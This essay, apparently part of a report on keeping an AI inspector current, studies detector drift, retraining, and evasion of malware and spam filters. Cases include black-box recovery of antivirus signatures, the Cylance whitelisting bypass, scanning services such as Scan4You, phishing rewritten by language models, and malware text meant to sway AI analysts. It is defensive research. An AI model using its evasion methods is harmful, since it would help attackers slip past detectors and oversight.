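Labelling would cost almost nothing if the classifier could do it. In the simplest version, the classifier labels the new files it is most confident about, then retrains on those labels. Minnei and colleagues found that this was worse than not retraining. On the Windows programs, F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.546 and 0.609, depending on the method and how many files the classifier labelled.

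When a malware classifier retrains on its own labels, its mistakes become training data, and the next version repeats them with more confidence. The effect resembles poisoning of a spam filter but requires no attacker. Minnei and colleagues found that these automatic labels helped only when people had labelled a small share of the files, below about 2%, and the classifier had already retrained on those. When people labelled more files, the automatic labels added little or did harm.

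*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled files more cautiously. During the first months of training, the method matches each unlabelled file with the most suitable labelled one and trains the classifier to represent the two alike. In later months, it selects the files least like any it has already processed and sends them to an analyst to label.

They compared it with HCL, a method that learns to place related malware close together and needs many labels. The table gives the AUT for malware from months after the initial training. The monthly score here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, so these numbers are not comparable with the F1 scores above.

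| Method and labels in initial training | Windows (BODMAS) | Android (AndroZoo) |
|---|---|---|
| HCL, all labels | 0.795 | 0.879 |
| HCL, 20% of labels | 0.613 | 0.780 |
| SEED, 20% of labels | 0.810 | 0.855 |

SEED matched HCL on the Windows files with a fifth of the initial labels, and it recovered most of what HCL had lost on the Android apps. Amalapuram and colleagues claim only that the two methods were competitive on APIGraph. The Windows test covered just seven months, after five months of training.

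### When to retrain

In all these comparisons, the classifier was retrained on a fixed schedule, usually monthly. Drebin's uneven decline suggests that a fixed interval is often wrong. An update in the summer of 2015 would have gained little, while one at the end of 2016 could have prevented a steep fall. Retraining only when something has changed would save work in stable periods and could lead to earlier updates when performance is falling quickly.

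Deciding when to retrain a classifier requires a reliable sign of change. Haque and colleagues used one method that measures how far a new file lies from the centre of the nearest known malware family and marks the file as drifted if that distance is unusually large relative to the spread within the family. Drifted files stood out clearly in the ten families tested. But the classifier may still label a drifted file correctly, and Haque and colleagues did not use the method to decide when to retrain.

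Minnei and colleagues tested a measure more relevant to defenders: whether each feature's link with malware or harmless software in the training data still holds in the new data. Classifiers tended to perform better when more of these links survived, with a correlation of 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. However, the measure requires labels for the new files, so it can explain a decline after people have labelled a batch but cannot give early warning without those labels.

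Amalapuram and colleagues point out that a classifier retrained mainly on new malware may no longer detect older kinds when they return, so their method mixes a selection of old files into each update. Minnei and colleagues kept all their old files, which was practical for collections of that size. They suggest that a system in long use could discard the oldest files, but that would risk the problem SpamAssassin had with its deleted rules.

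### Who supplies the labels

The figure of 80 labels a day comes from a 2015 study by Miller and colleagues, but later researchers interpret it differently. Pendlebury and colleagues cite it as the number of files an average company can label by hand, while Amalapuram and colleagues cite it as the number a typical analyst can review. For a company with ten analysts, the second reading implies ten times as many labels a day.

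On the first reading, even the methods that need few labels may need more than a company can supply. EMBER has roughly 2,000 programs for each day it covers, so labelling 10% would mean about 200 a day. AndroZoo grew from 8.5 million apps in early 2019 to 22.6 million about five years later, an average of some 7,700 new apps a day. Eighty labels a day would cover about 1% of those. The 1% and 2% rows in the tables above are therefore a better guide than the 10% row to what a single company could achieve by manual labelling.

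Defenders can avoid most of this work by taking labels from VirusTotal, but Miller and colleagues found that its verdicts take about a year to become stable, as Pendlebury and colleagues report. Haq and colleagues saw detection of already known malware level off much sooner, within 30 days. In LAMDA, 91% of the malicious apps from 2013 have more detections now than AndroZoo originally recorded.

The results of the retraining experiments are therefore somewhat optimistic, because the labels added at the end of each simulated month had been revised over years. A company retraining in March 2016 would have had only the verdicts available then, which were least reliable for the newest malware. An experiment can follow the first rule for honest tests, which bars training on later apps, and still use labels based on later information.

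Labels for new files can change, so Amalapuram and colleagues have SEED wait a fixed time before adding those files to the stock it reuses in later training. The delay gives wrong labels time to be corrected, which helps keep the classifier from learning the same mistakes repeatedly, but it also postpones some of what the classifier could learn about new malware. A defender has to weigh the delay against the need to respond quickly.

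The operators of an AI inspector could not look up dozens of other verdicts on a suspicious training run. People with access to confidential material would have to determine whether the run broke the rules. They would probably produce far fewer than 80 labels a day, but they would also have far fewer cases to judge.

### Why keeping up with drift does not stop an evader

Retraining improves detection in these experiments, but the 2017 apps are the same whether or not Drebin was retrained in 2016. The experiments therefore measure only how well a classifier keeps up with changes that would have happened anyway. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a classifier as an artificially induced worst case of concept drift, and leave defending against them as an open problem.

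Classifiers like Drebin tend to put too much weight on a few features that work very well on the training data, which makes them vulnerable to both drift and evasion. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that these features may become obsolete as software changes. An evader would also naturally target them first, as Lowd and Meek found when they attacked a spam filter that had a few very large weights. Spreading the weight over more features could help against both problems, but defenders would still need to find out when an evasion has succeeded.

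Active learning may be poor at detecting deliberate evasion. Methods that select the least certain files for labeling work well against drift because unfamiliar programs often score near the threshold. But an evader with access to the classifier can keep changing a program until it scores as clearly harmless. No person will then inspect the program, and the next version of the classifier will not be trained on a corrected label. Setting aside doubtful files for inspection has the same gap. If the system also trains on the classifier's own labels, it may add the disguised program to the training data as a clear example of harmless software.

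Choosing some files at random closes part of the gap, because random selection ignores how confident the classifier is. Suppose defenders label 1% of all files at random and an evader sends 300 disguised ones. The chance that the defenders examine at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In Minnei and colleagues' Windows test, choosing every file at random instead of by the best method lowered F1 by 0.016 at a budget of 1% and by 0.039 at 10%. Using only part of the budget for random checks should reduce F1 less.

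Random checks work much less well against an evader who needs to succeed only once. If an inspected party hides a single forbidden training run among thousands of permitted ones, checking a random 1% of the runs has a 1% chance of finding it.

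## Keeping detection rules secret

To make a program pass as harmless, malware authors have to find out what the detector measures. Most defenders try to hide this. Google does not publish the weights in Gmail's spam filter, and antivirus companies treat their signatures as trade secrets. SpamAssassin and ClamAV are exceptions, since anyone, including spammers and virus writers, can download their rules.

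Cryptographers, by contrast, usually publish their methods. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole method, an idea now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should have to stay hidden. Publishing the method also lets outsiders look for flaws.

Detectors don't fit the principle well, because they have nothing quite like a key. Trying a key with one wrong digit on a good cipher produces gibberish and no hint of how close the guess was, but someone who changes one line of a virus and scans it again learns whether that line mattered. Still, the principle suggests relying on secrets that are easy to replace. A signature database that changes several times a day is a little like a key. The code that chooses which features of a file to measure is more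 like the cipher, since changing it may take a new version of the product.

To deal with adaptive spammers, Fawcett suggested concealing the defender's methods, building in deception, and releasing updates faster. Concealment only has to last until the next release. If an evader needs six hours to work out a rule and the defender replaces it every day, the evader can use the result for 18 hours. If the defender replaces it every four hours, the evader finishes after the rule has changed, and the result helps only if the new rule is so similar that the old disguise still works.

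Deception can slow evaders down. A mail provider might accept a spam message and put it in the spam folder, so the spammer gets no rejection notice. The spammer can still open an account with that provider to check where messages land, but a legitimate sender may never find out that a message was filtered as spam.

### On the evader's machine or the company's servers

Anyone who installs an antivirus product can take it apart and read its signatures or model. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* that this is tedious and that analysts have to repeat it for each product. It is easier to leave the product intact and scan as many altered files as necessary. If the computer is offline, the antivirus company cannot see these tests.

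If the company's servers make the decision, the evader no longer has a copy of the rules. The company can count and limit the evader's tests, and perhaps keep the tested files. It can also change a rule without waiting for customers to install anything. But the servers still have to return a verdict, so the evader can keep learning from the results, though more slowly and with less privacy.

Antivirus products also have to protect offline computers, so they keep many of their rules on the machine. Most of the desktop products that Zhu and colleagues tested gave the same results offline, so someone could probably have studied one of those on a disconnected computer and learned almost as much.

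### Recovering signatures from verdicts

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) worked out virus scanners' hidden signatures using only the scanners' verdicts. They tested three commercial scanners with up-to-date signatures on eight viruses written in Visual Basic. Their program encoded part of a virus so that the scanner could not read it, then checked whether the scanner still raised an alarm. If it did not, the encoded part contained some of the signature. The program could then narrow down the signature's location by halving the encoded part.

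The number of scans needed to find a virus's signature grows in proportion to *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of statements in the virus and *k* is the number in the signature. Narrowing 1,000 statements down to one takes about ten scans, so finding a signature of four statements would take around 40, or less than a minute at one scan per second. Lowd and Meek's attackers needed a median of at least 10,000 queries to find a way to disguise spam by changing few words, partly because the filters spread the evidence over many words.

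The table gives results for four of the viruses. The first figure in each cell is the share of the virus that the signature covered. The second is the share of copies that the scanner missed after Christodorescu and Jha disguised them in various ways.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%, missed 12% | 41%, missed 12% | 100%, missed 75% |
| Melissa | 100%, missed 87% | 100%, missed 100% | 23%, missed 5% |
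| Lucky2 | 6%, missed 85% | 100%, missed 100% | 22%, missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%, missed 56% | 100%, missed 100% | 20%, missed 38% |

In five of the twelve cases, the signature covered the whole virus, so there were no particular lines to find. But these scanners missed at least 75% of the disguised copies, because a small change often broke the match, even if the evader didn't know the signature. The other seven signatures generally detected more disguised copies, but the program could identify the lines they relied on.

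Thirteen years later, Wressnegger and colleagues tried a similar method on 9,969 malicious files, most of them Windows programs. ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products detected all of them. For each product, the researchers grouped the files by the name the product gave the malware and tried to recover one signature per name.

| Product | Malware names | Byte pattern recovered | Hash identified | Neither |
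|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 1,327 | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Commercial product A | 277 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Commercial product B | 522 | 13% | 62% | 25% |
| Commercial product C | 282 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Commercial product D | 586 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Across the four commercial products, the method recovered a byte pattern for 46% of the names, identified a hash for 41%, and failed for the remaining 13%. Wressnegger and colleagues report corresponding averages of 38%, 54% and 8%, but these include ClamAV, whose signatures are public.

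They could check the accuracy of the recovered patterns only for ClamAV. About half matched the real ones almost perfectly, and three-quarters differed by no more than 4%. The patterns for the commercial products may be less exact. The method also couldn't recover signatures that a product applies only after unpacking a file or running it.

Only 5.2% of the recovered signatures fully overlapped with another product's, so an evader who had worked out one company's signature would usually have to start again for the next. But the recovery method is automatic, so for signatures like these, secrecy probably delays an evader by minutes or hours per product.

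In *Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis*, Filiol (2006) found that most of the commercial scanners he tested could not resist black-box analysis. He thought this weakness encouraged copycats to produce more variants of existing malware. He proposed a scanning scheme that includes a random element and greatly limits what a copycat can learn from testing. According to Filiol, copycats could get past it only by working together, and the scheme could also help investigators identify them.

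Working together may not be very hard, since evaders can share results or buy several copies of a product. Filiol's idea partly resembles Graham's personal spam filters, which limited the value of what a spammer learned from one user. Varying an AI inspector from site to site would conflict with verifying that every party has the same model. The operators could instead run the same program everywhere with a different secret random number at each site.

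### The exception in Cylance's model

Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry, sold a product that classified programs with a neural network. This classifier contained a shortcut, although a learned classifier should be harder to work out than a signature of a few lines.

On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, announced a way to get malware past Cylance's AI antimalware product. Two Skylight executives had analysed the product's engine and model, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. SecurityWeek reported that the product appeared to give special treatment to files associated with a certain video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious program often made the product classify it as harmless.

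The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) attributes the bypass to Cylance's unusual whitelisting design. Companies normally whitelist a program to keep a detector from flagging it by mistake. Cylance's design also exempted malware that contained enough of the right text.

A recovered signature helps an evader disguise one virus or family, but the weakness in Cylance's AI-based antivirus engine applied to many kinds of malware at once. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* reports that the bypass worked on more than 83% of 384 malicious files. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests and disputed that the method was "universal". Even at that rate, an evader with several pieces of malware could expect to get some through with very little effort or skill.

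Skylight published without first warning BlackBerry Cylance, which confirmed the problem and promised an automatic fix within days (BlackBerry Cylance, 2019). On 21 July, three days after the announcement, the company said it had fixed the model on its servers and would send new software to customers' computers "in the next few days". The CERT Coordination Center dates the automatic patch to 21 July, so some customers may have received it sooner than promised.

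To repair the flaw, Cylance added a check to the product for signs that someone had manipulated a file's features, and another to the model for whether a few features carried too much weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Three days was a fast response, but the exception had existed for longer, and criminals may have found it before Skylight did. Secrecy probably protected Cylance for a while, perhaps months or years, although nobody has measured how long. It also made the flaw harder to find for people who would have reported it. An earlier outside review could have been very useful, since the company fixed the flaw within days of learning about it.

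The company later asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to check the repair. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's technique and others, and the updated product detected every altered file. The post does not give the number of files or a false-positive rate, although removing an exception could easily cause more false alarms.

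The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the patch to block Skylight's specific text and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features would leave "adequate freedom for tampering". It advised companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

### Testing malware in private

Malware authors often don't need to know a detector's rules, because they can test whether a file will get through by scanning it with the products their victims are likely to use. VirusTotal offers such scans for free, but it shares submitted files with antivirus companies, so criminals set up private services that promised not to share anything.

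Scan4You, one of the largest of these services, operated from 2009 until at least 2016 and checked files with more than 30 antivirus engines. Trend Micro, an antivirus company that investigated the service, reported prices of about 15 cents per scan or $30 per month. At 15 cents each, the 40 scans in the signature example above would have cost $6.

American prosecutors said that Scan4You had thousands of users. One user tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops in the United States. Another used the service while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers. Some of this malware might have succeeded without the tests, so these figures don't measure the damage Scan4You caused. One operator, Jurijs Martisevs, pleaded guilty in March 2018. A jury convicted the other, Ruslans Bondars, that May, and a judge sentenced him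 to 14 years in prison.

Keeping antivirus rules secret gave defenders almost no extra time against Scan4You's customers, who could alter a file and retest it until no engine flagged it before releasing it. Defenders could start responding only after the release. Behaviour monitoring could still catch malware that had passed every scan, because scanning a file does not show how a product will react when the program runs.

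Scan4You could stop antivirus products from reporting scanned files to their makers. But it also let customers check whether a web address was on a blocklist, which required querying the antivirus companies' servers. In 2012, Trend Micro noticed that computers in Latvia were checking addresses shortly before attackers began to use them. The servers had revealed their verdicts to Scan4You, but the queries led Trend Micro's researchers to the service. Arrests followed about five years later.

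In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which the Dutch police called one of the largest services of this kind in the world. Investigators linked its operators to two services that disguised malware, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. A customer could buy a disguise, test it on AVCheck, and get another if an engine detected the malware. The authorities seem to have published no estimate of AVCheck's customers or their victims comparable to the figures for Scan4You. But the fact that such a large service was operating seven years after the Scan4You convictions suggests that demand had persisted.

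An inspected party with its own copy of an AI inspector would not need such a service. If the party could test files only through a server that the other parties also monitored, its tests would leave a record. A long series of slightly altered files would be suspicious even if the inspector passed the last one.

### Scrutiny and appeals

Secrecy also hinders people trying to improve detectors. Christodorescu and Jha had to test commercial scanners from the outside because the scanners' methods were proprietary. Quarta, Salvioni and colleagues later wrote in *Toward systematically exploring antivirus engines* that it was "still unclear how AVs work internally".

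Outside tests have nevertheless found some weak rules. When Christodorescu and Jha changed a single capital letter in a virus to lower case, some scanners stopped detecting it, even though Visual Basic ignores case in keywords. While they were editing their paper, an antivirus program quarantined the document because it contained the signatures they had recovered.

Wressnegger and colleagues inserted recovered byte patterns into harmless programs. The four commercial products raised an alarm for 55% of the patterns, with individual products ranging from 23% to 94%. An attacker who knows such a pattern can therefore use an antivirus program to harm its owner. In one demonstration, an email containing a pattern could make the recipient's antivirus program delete or quarantine the file that held all their mail.

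Publishing the signatures would not have been enough to prevent this. ClamAV's signatures are public, yet it raised an alarm for 95% of its inserted patterns, a higher rate than any of the commercial products. Publishing signatures makes faults easier to find, but someone still has to look for them and fix them. A published rule can also stay useful, as SpamAssassin's long-lasting rule about message separators showed.

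Secret rules are particularly hard on people whose mail or software a detector wrongly flags. When Zhu and colleagues disguised harmless programs with the kind of tool companies use to prevent copying, many antivirus engines flagged the programs. A small developer who uses such a tool may not be able to tell that the tool caused the alarm. The developer can ask each antivirus company to correct its verdict, but if a company only adds the file's fingerprint to a list of exceptions, its engine may flag the program's next version too.

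SpamAssassin itemises its verdicts, so a legitimate sender can see that a line in capital letters added to the score and rewrite it. A spammer can use the same information, so a defender who explains verdicts also informs evaders.

Appeals would matter more for an AI inspector. A state accused of breaking an agreement would want to see the evidence, and other states would probably not accept an accusation based on a secret score. But the evidence need not reveal how the inspector found the violation. A report could identify the code that seems to break a rule, and human reviewers could check that code against the agreement.

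The operators could still keep secret which files the inspector will examine closely and what it will check them for. They could choose these at random and change them every day, much as the users of a cipher change its key. Keeping the model's weights secret might help too, but if they leaked, the operators would have to train and test a new model.

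## Spam and malware rewritten by language models

Customers of Scan4You and AVCheck kept altering a file until no antivirus engine flagged it. A language model can now alter emails as well as programs, in seconds and at little cost. If this has made detectors go out of date faster, a filter that nobody updates should fail sooner than it used to. Researchers could test this by freezing a spam filter, as they froze Drebin, and comparing how fast its accuracy falls on mail from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the available evidence is less direct.

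### How much spam language models write

The best count of spam and malicious email written by language models comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

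Nobody could know for certain which of these emails a model had written. But people almost certainly wrote the ones sent before ChatGPT, so flagging any of those as AI-written was a mistake. Hao and colleagues used these early emails, along with emails they had generated themselves, to calibrate three detectors of AI-written text. They estimated with the most precise detector that by April 2025 models were writing at least about 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee, such as a finance chief, to transfer money.

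A cautious count of this kind tends to be too low. Suppose a detector flags 2% of the mail from before ChatGPT and 60% of the emails known to come from a model. If it then flags 31% of this month's spam, the true share of AI-written spam is (31 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 50%. Counting only the flagged messages would give 31%. The count could also be too high, because the method assumes that human spammers wrote in 2025 much as they had in 2022.

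Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than human-written ones. Some spam messages looked like reworded versions of each other, which suggested that attackers were testing which wording worked best. The AI-written emails put about as much pressure on the reader as human-written ones did. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Hao as saying that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

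Barracuda thinks the better writing "likely" helps emails get past filters, and Hao said that it makes spam harder to detect. Their data can't show whether this is true, because the collection contains only emails that Barracuda detected. Any well-written spam that got past the filter would be missing. The study does show that Barracuda was still catching a great deal of AI-written spam in 2025.

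### Does AI-written mail get through more often?

Companies that sell email filters say that AI-written attacks are better at evading them. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026), a press release for a new product, gives results from more than 20,000 phishing, scam and malware emails. AI-written attacks reached the inbox more than half the time and evaded filters 75% more effectively than human-written ones, which therefore got through roughly 30% of the time.

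However, 72.6% of the successful AI-written attacks passed email authentication, and AegisAI says the attackers were using hijacked accounts with good records. Suppose filters let through 70% of attacks from hijacked accounts and 20% of all others, whoever wrote them. If 60% of the AI-written attacks and 20% of the human-written ones came from hijacked accounts, the filters would let through 50% of the AI-written attacks and 30% of the human-written ones. That is close to the gap AegisAI reports, even though wording has no effect in this example.

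A smaller test from Teesside University used 63 phishing emails that researchers wrote with GPT-4. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails, an error rate few users would accept. The researchers would need to send human-written phishing emails from the same accounts to find out whether the AI wording mattered.

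*PiMRef* (2025) claims that emails written by a model and tailored to the recipient can escape almost all phishing detectors. It argues that detectors learn features of past phishing, such as urgent wording, and fail when attackers stop using them. This is plausible in general, but urgency is an odd example because Hao and colleagues found it unchanged.

The effect on human readers is better documented. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants. A program searched the web for information about each participant and had a model write a tailored email. Almost three times as many people clicked on these as on generic phishing emails, and it made little difference whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. So the gain came from the personal details rather than the quality of the prose.

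Tailoring may also make filtering harder because the messages in a campaign share less text. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports this argument from the software company Kaseya, which says attackers can now drop the templates whose repetition gave them away. But spammers' software was already making each image in their spam look different in 2006, and filters adapted.

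### A kit that rewrites blocked emails

*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes TheMailer, a phishing kit found by the security company Varonis. The kit sends test emails and checks where they land. If one goes to the spam folder, a language model rewrites it and the kit tries again. Another option is supposed to remove the typical traits of AI writing. According to ilSoftware.it's *Allarme TheMailer*, the kit appeared on a criminal forum in March 2026, and a licence costs up to $6,000. One screenshot showed a list of 145,133 email addresses, mostly at Japanese companies and universities.

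In 2005, Lowd and Meek simulated spammers who used the same loop of testing and changing messages, and who needed thousands of tests to find good words. A language model can write a fluent new message for each test, which may cut the number of tests considerably, but none of the accounts of TheMailer includes a success rate.

How well the loop works should depend on why the filter blocked the message. Suppose the filter judges only the text and blocks 95% of rewritten versions, more or less at random. The kit would then have a 90% chance of getting at least one through in 45 attempts. If the filter blocked the message because of the sender's domain, all 45 would fail. Real filters use both kinds of evidence, so a good rewrite might help a message from a sender with a middling reputation but not one from a known spammer.

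It's also unwise to trust a criminal's advertisement. Earlier in 2026 Varonis examined another kit, Bluekit. *Meet Bluekit* (Varonis, 2026) says the kit advertised more than 40 website templates and automatic domain registration. Bluekit also had an AI assistant for planning campaigns, but Techzine's *Bluekit combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform* reports that Varonis found the assistant fairly immature because its drafts needed more editing before anyone could use them.

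### PROMPTFLUX

For malware, the nearest equivalent is PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a dropper, a program that installs other software. PROMPTFLUX can query Gemini, Google's language model, for new code that antivirus programs will not recognise. One version requests an hourly rewrite of the whole program, including the part that makes the request, so that each copy could produce the next.

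Google considered the malware experimental. Its author had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code and limited the number of requests to Gemini. In that state, the malware showed no ability to compromise a victim's computer or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources connected with it.

The engine that rewrites PROMPTFLUX's code is on a server, as Storm's was, so analysts cannot take it apart as they did the Mutation Engine. But PROMPTFLUX needs an internet connection and an access key that Google can cancel. Every copy must also contain the key and the request, so defenders can search for them unless the rewriting hides them too.

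In 2007 some malware servers were already producing a modified program every 15 minutes, so an hourly rewrite isn't fast. A language model might change the code more deeply, but it might also break it. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of leaving the program working, about 79% of copies would still work after a day of hourly rewriting, and only 18% after a week. Someone who generates variants on a server can test them first, which is much harder for a program running unattended on a victim's machine.

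Three of the five AI-using programs on Google's list had appeared in real operations, but Google does not describe any of them as using a model to rewrite itself. One was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. It queries a language model for commands to collect documents. HONESTCUE, found later, uses Gemini to write part of its code on demand and runs the result without saving it to disk. Security Affairs reports that researchers thought a single person or small group was testing it as a proof of concept.

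### Unit 42's count

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, examines how much AI-linked malware reaches real victims. The team started with 405 files that had some connection to AI, however loose, and found only 12 of them in records from customers' computers. The others were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their own defenses, and ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

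Even among the 12, the connection with AI was sometimes slight.

| Malware | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Fake recipe application | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as malware posing as an AI application |
| Oyster, in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write code for such installers quickly |
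| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reports linked its delivery to AI |
| A fake component of a Chinese security product | 1 | It arrived alongside lures with AI branding |

(Unit 42 mentions seven variants of FunkSec in its text but includes eight in its list of files, which makes the total 12.) Palo Alto Networks' products detected all of them by usual methods such as behaviour monitoring. The fake recipe application reached more than 50 organisations but never ran successfully on a protected computer.

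Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs. This fits the FunkSec files, which shared underlying code and all tried to switch off Windows Defender and delete the victim's backups. Their author compiled seven of them between 1 and 6 January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from a language model, although a busy programmer could manage it without one.

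The count has two weaknesses. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX and fourteen months before Unit 42 published its analysis. More seriously, Unit 42 searched for exact fingerprints, so it would have missed malware that rewrote itself on every computer. The count is good evidence that few of the publicly known samples were in real use, but weak evidence about self-rewriting malware, which PROMPTFLUX was meant to become.

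Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that 39% of its AI-assisted samples had no detections from signature-based antivirus engines when it collected them. This is compatible with Unit 42's findings, because a file with no matching signature may still be detected by its behavior when it runs. New malware written without AI often lacks a signature too, so the 39% would be more informative if compared with the same figure for that malware. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware to known targeted attacks.

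Attackers' use of AI has grown since Unit 42's data ended. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported "early indicators" and proofs of concept, but by May it described use on an "industrial scale". Its November update, covered in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), describes AI agents carrying out whole stages of attacks. In at least one case, attackers used AI to turn a newly released software patch into a working attack without human help. Google's analysts wrote that these tools "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to spot. The analysts expect that to change. So far, the clearest effect is that defenders have less time to install patches, which is a different problem from detectors going out of date sooner.

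### What rewriting leaves unchanged

A phishing campaign that Microsoft detected on 18 August 2025 shows that a filter can catch a disguise it has never seen. According to Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025), the attackers used a small company's hijacked account to send emails carrying an image file that could run code. They disguised the code's instructions as words such as "revenue" and "shares", so that it looked like part of a business report. Microsoft thinks a language model probably wrote the code.

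Microsoft's filter blocked the campaign anyway. The attackers had addressed the emails to the hijacked account that sent them and hidden the real recipients. The attachment's name made it look like a PDF. The code led to a domain that Microsoft already associated with phishing, and the website there tracked visitors in a suspicious way. Rewriting the code would not have changed any of this. The filter also treated the disguise as a sign of malice, although the method was new.

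This was one small campaign, and the account comes from Microsoft, which sells the filter and could only describe campaigns it had noticed. But the account is consistent with Cofense's figures on reused infrastructure and with what happened in the invisible-character campaign.

Microsoft also suggests that AI rewriting leaves new traces defenders can use. Its AI tool, Security Copilot, pointed to long descriptive names with random endings, generic comments and a needlessly elaborate structure. These traces may not stay useful for long, because honest programmers use the same models. If a trait occurs in 50% of malicious scripts and 1% of legitimate ones, finding it multiplies the odds that a script is malicious by 50. Once the trait occurs in 25% of legitimate scripts, finding it only doubles those odds.

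Rewriting may do the most damage when an attack is almost entirely text. Help Net Security reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, meaning they sought a reply or a routine business action. Such emails give a filter no link or attachment to examine. Yet Hao and colleagues found far less AI writing in business email compromise than in ordinary spam, perhaps because automation saves little work for a fraudster who writes only a few careful emails. *PiMRef* proposes checking emails against known facts instead of learned features of wording. An email that claims to come from a supplier should fail if the supplier doesn't own the sending domain, however well it is written. An email from a hijacked account would still pass, as it would with sender authentication.

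Some malware authors now add text meant to persuade an AI analyst that a program is harmless. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) reports for Cisco Talos that the best techniques worked in about 35% of test runs. Fetterman adds that defenders can always detect such text because it has to be in plain language. An AI inspector would likewise read material written by the party it is checking, and an attempt to sway it would give human reviewers good reason to look more closely.

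## How often an AI inspector would need updating

The table compares the main cases. Time to adapt is the period from the release of a detector or a repair to the first successful evasion, and "unknown" means nobody seems to have published a figure.

| What defenders tried to detect | Time to adapt | Response time | How long the repair held | What stayed reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses using the Mutation Engine, 1992 | Unknown | 5 to 8 months for the best scanners, over 2 years for the worst | Unknown | The virus body, once decrypted |
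| Spam padded with innocent words, 2005 (experiment) | An hour to a day | Unknown | Unknown | Retrained filters, but only against known word lists |
| Image spam, 2005–07 | Unknown | Over a year | About 6 years, until a large return in 2013 | Reading the text in the image |
| PDF spam, 2007 | Unknown | At most 11 weeks | Unknown | Tools that examine attachments |
| Files altered on a server, 2007 | About 15 minutes per file | Unknown | Minutes, for a fingerprint of one file | What the program did when it ran |
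| Botnet spam, cut off at McColo, 2008 | 4 months | Unknown | 4 months | Nothing for long |
| Malware using the exception in Cylance's model, 2019 | Unknown | 3 days on the company's servers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Android malware from 2015 on, with a classifier frozen in 2014 | Nobody was evading it (half-life about 2 years) | Monthly retraining, in experiments | Unknown | Features of a few long-lived malware families |
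| Spam with invisible characters, 2026 | Unknown | No repair needed | Existing checks worked throughout the months measured | Reputation of senders and links |
| Text and code rewritten by language models, 2025–26 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sender reputation and behaviour |

The known times to adapt range from 15 minutes to four months. I wouldn't average them, because people mostly write about attacks that caused trouble, so the cases are not a random sample. Hardly anyone recorded how long a repair lasted, probably because people measured a trick closely while it was getting through and lost interest once it stopped.

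The last column is more consistent, since most of the checks that lasted relied on something the evader couldn't easily change. Arms inspectors have also used such a check. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this case and argues that AI has no comparable physical measurement. An AI inspector would need updates because it would have to judge code, logs and documents, which people can rewrite.

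### Steady decay

Suppose a detector loses the same share of its remaining detection rate every month. If its half-life is *h*, its detection rate after a time *t* is

D(t) = D(0) × 2^(−t/h)

To keep the rate above a fraction *f* of its starting value, the operators must update it at least once every

h × log₂(1/f)

| Fraction of the starting rate to keep | Interval | If the half-life is 1 year | If the half-life is 2 years |
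|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32*h* | 118 days | 235 days |
| 90% | 0.15*h* | 55 days | 111 days |
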